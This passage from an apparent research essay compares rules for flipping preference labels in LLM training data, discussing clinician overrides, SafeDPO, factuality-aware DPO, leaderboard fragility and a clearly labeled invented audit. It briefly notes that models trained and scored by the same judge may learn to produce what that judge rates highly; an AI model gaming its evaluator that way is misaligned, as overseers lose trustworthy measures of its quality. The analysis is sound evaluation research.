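| −1 | +1 | Flips | Flips |
| −2 | −1 | Flips | Label stands |

In the first row, neither answer has failed, but the chosen one has minor issues and the other has none worth mentioning. This is the kind of case in dispute over the any-flaw rule. Under that rule, a clinician who preferred an otherwise much better answer despite a small slip loses their vote because they reported the slip honestly. A cut-off at −1 has a drawback too, because in the third row it leaves a dangerous answer ahead of a merely misleading one. A cut-off at −2 would flip that label.

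Elsewhere, the paper says the override applied when clinicians explicitly flagged an answer as unsafe or inaccurate, which sounds more like a threshold rule. The paper doesn't report how many flips fall into each row, so readers can't tell from the published figures how much the choice of wording matters.

The override also reverses the clinician's choice whenever the two criteria disagree. If one answer scores higher on accuracy and the other on harmlessness, the rejected answer will score higher on one of them, whichever answer the clinician chooses. A team using both criteria has to say which comes first, or combine them before comparing answers.

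More fundamentally, this override corrects only for flaws the clinician had already noticed, but the proposal to let one objection decide was meant to catch errors that most raters miss. A label from a rater who knew about a flaw and still preferred the response deserves more trust than one from a rater who never saw the flaw. An override based on another expert's confirmed objection would be closer to that proposal.

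SafeDPO, a related method for training safer models, is more restrained. *BSO* (2026) describes it as starting from data in which each response is labeled "safe" or "unsafe", and flipping the preference only if the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe. This is close to a threshold rule, with the threshold implicit in the decision about what counts as unsafe.

### Why a new ranking proves little

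Elhassan and colleagues ranked the 13 models again after applying the override. Several of the more conservative models moved up, while some persuasive but clinically weaker ones moved down. Before the override, the model that clinicians preferred most had failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of its answers, compared with 7.2% for a more conservative model.

The researchers warn that the models did not all face the same tasks. Models were chosen to suit each medical specialty, and those that can read images more often received difficult cases. On electrocardiograms, for example, 86.9% of answers failed on accuracy, so a model that was given many of them would look worse than one that mostly answered questions about reproductive health, where 2.9% failed. Differences in case difficulty may explain some of the movement in the ranking.

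Even with identical tasks, a changed ranking would be weak evidence that the labels had improved. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), Huang, Shen and colleagues searched for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change which model came first. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between anonymous responses, removing 2 of 57,477 votes was enough. On MT-bench, which uses carefully designed questions and expert annotators, it took 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%.

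They deliberately removed the most influential votes, and removing the same number at random would usually do much less. But the clinical override changes 4.0% to 6.1% of the fully rated labels, and a flip does more than a removal because it takes a win from one model and gives it to another, so it would be surprising if the order had stayed the same. A team could compare the override with the same number of random flips, but even if the override shifted the order much more, that would only show that its flips favoured particular models.

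The study doesn't test the two things that matter most for choosing a rule: whether the override works better with a severity threshold, and whether the flipped labels are better by a standard independent of the scores that caused the flips.

### Training on flipped labels

Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, went further and trained models on flipped labels. GPT-4o-mini first judged whether each response was factual. If only the rejected response was factual, the researchers swapped the two labels. They then trained the models with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which adjusts a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

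They told their judge to fail a response with "ANY issue", including a claim that couldn't be verified, vague reasoning or a missing critical fact. This is an any-flaw rule with a very broad definition of a flaw. Under it, the three vague sentences about backups would probably fail along with the detailed guide, so the original preference for the guide would stand, which removes much of the reward for hedging.

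The researchers tested the effect of flipping alone on five models. The figures below are the share of answers that scored under 5 out of 10 for factuality.

| Model | DPO on original labels | DPO on flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.0% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 23.8% | 17.6% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 29.0% | 26.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.2% | 6.4% |

Flipping reduced errors for all five models, though only slightly for two. The complete method, which also makes training push harder on pairs where only one response is factual, reduced errors further for four of the five. It also raised helpfulness scores on the researchers' own test prompts and left them roughly unchanged on AlpacaEval. On one set of questions, the researchers describe the answers from models trained this way as more cautious and concise.

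This is some evidence that a strict override can make a model more factual without making it useless. However, GPT-4o-mini both labeled the training data and scored the trained models, so the models may partly have learned to produce responses that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. Its scores did correlate well with people's on a sample (0.8). The training data also included responses into which a language model had inserted two or three factual errors, which are easier to condemn than a typo. Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that a label of "factual" or "not factual" can't distinguish a partly correct answer from a wrong one, so their results can't show whether ignoring minor errors would have worked better.

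### What a team should measure

A labeling team could answer the open questions by auditing its own data. The team would need existing labels, a list of confirmed flaws in both responses of each pair, and a severity grade for each flaw. It would then apply the any-flaw rule and take five measurements.

The **flip rate** is the share of labels that the rule changes. If the rate is low, the choice of rule hardly matters, and an audit has to cover more labels to find enough flips. At the clinicians' rate of 4.0% to 6.1%, a team would have to review roughly 2,000 to 3,000 labels to find 120 flips.

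The team counts how many flips are based on minor flaws and how many on serious ones, because a few very good flips can otherwise hide a larger number of bad ones. The graders shouldn't know which response originally won.

**Blind expert review.** Experts compare the two responses in each flipped pair without knowing the old label, the new one or the rule. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* uses a suitable setup for a different purpose. Its annotators see two responses without the model names, the automatic scores or the automatic scorer's preference. But its instructions shouldn't be copied in full, because they make correctness the primary consideration and count length, fluency and formatting only when the responses are otherwise tied. Experts following such instructions would tend to endorse the any-flaw rule because they had been told to apply a similar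 one. They should instead say which response they would rather give the user.

The experts should see the evidence for every confirmed flaw, since they would otherwise miss many of them, as the original raters did. They should also be new to the data. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) checked preference labels from NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset against the same annotations that had produced them. Agreement was 100%, which proves nothing, so the paper relied on a held-out annotator instead. Similarly, if a clinician's accuracy score caused a flip, that score can't also confirm the flip.

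Mixing in pairs whose labels did not flip stops the experts from guessing that every pair is disputed, and it shows how often they disagree with ordinary labels. If they would reverse 20% of the labels that the rule left unchanged, then endorsing 25% of its flips is weak evidence for the rule.

**False objections.** Someone rechecks the flaw behind each flip, and the team records how many of the flaws don't exist. Confirming flaws more carefully would prevent these flips, but not those based on real but trivial flaws.

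The team compares the average length of the winning responses before and after the flips. The any-flaw rule's bias towards short answers should make the winners shorter, but some of that shortening may be an improvement, especially if the original raters favoured long answers too much, as the clinicians may have. The team should therefore measure the shortening separately for the flips that experts endorsed and the ones they rejected. If the rejected flips account for most of the shortening, the rule is discarding useful content.

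Developers can control some of this in advance when they build new pairs. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues capped the difference in length and required the more factual response's share of correct claims to be more than ten percentage points higher. That second requirement kept trivial differences in accuracy from deciding a pair.

### An invented audit

The following numbers are made up to show the arithmetic. A team applies the any-flaw rule to 1,000 labels, and 120 of them flip. Of these, 70 flip because of minor flaws and 50 because of serious ones. Experts then review all 120 pairs. To keep the example simple, we assume they never call a tie.

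| Flips | Number | Experts prefer the new winner | Experts prefer the old winner | Net gain in better labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor flaws | 70 | 20 | 50 | −30 |
| Serious flaws | 50 | 45 | 5 | +40 |
| All (any-flaw rule) | 120 | 65 | 55 | +10 |

The any-flaw rule makes 65 labels better and 55 worse, a net gain of 10 good labels. A threshold rule that ignores minor flaws makes only the 50 serious flips and gains 40. A team that tested only the any-flaw rule would see an improvement and might adopt it without realising that the minor flips had reduced the gain by 30.

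Suppose the minor flips also replace 600-word winners with 250-word ones, while the serious flips replace 600-word winners with 500-word ones. Across all 1,000 labels, the any-flaw rule lowers the average length of the winning responses by 29.5 words, and 24.5 of those come from the minor flips. The threshold rule lowers it by 5 words.

### Figures that would reverse the result

Both rules make the same 50 serious flips, so the comparison depends only on the 70 minor ones. The any-flaw rule is better if experts endorse more than half of those minor flips. If they endorsed 40 instead of 20, the minor flips would add a net 10 labels, giving the any-flaw rule a net gain of 50 labels, compared with 40 for the threshold rule.

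Whether any override is worth having depends on the serious flips. If experts endorsed only 20 of those 50, the threshold rule would produce 10 fewer correct labels than the team started with, and the any-flaw rule would produce 40 fewer. The team should then keep its original labels and find out what went wrong with its objections or its severity grades.

False objections could also change the result. If 15 of the 50 bad minor flips were based on flaws that did not exist, better confirmation would remove them, leaving 20 good flips and 35 bad ones, which is still a loss. With 30 such cases, good and bad minor flips would be equal after confirmation, and with more than 30, the any-flaw rule would be better.

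The sample also has to be large enough. With 20 of 70 flips endorsed, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 19% to 40%, which is entirely below half. If the team had reviewed only 14 minor flips and experts had endorsed 4, the rate would be the same, but the interval would run from about 12% to 55%. Because that interval includes half, the team couldn't rule out that the any-flaw rule was better.

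These sums count every label equally. Suppose experts also rate the strength of each preference from 1 to 3, as NVIDIA's annotators did. If the 20 good minor flips average 3 points and the 50 bad ones average 1, the good flips gain 60 points and the bad ones lose 50. The any-flaw rule now comes out ahead, because its mistakes are mostly between responses that are almost equally good. The opposite pattern seems more likely when a typo makes a much better guide lose, but a team can check. It shouldn't read too much into a narrow result, because the audit of HelpSteer3 found that strength ratings carry real information but did not establish that the steps between them are equal, so a preference of 3 may not be worth three preferences of 1.
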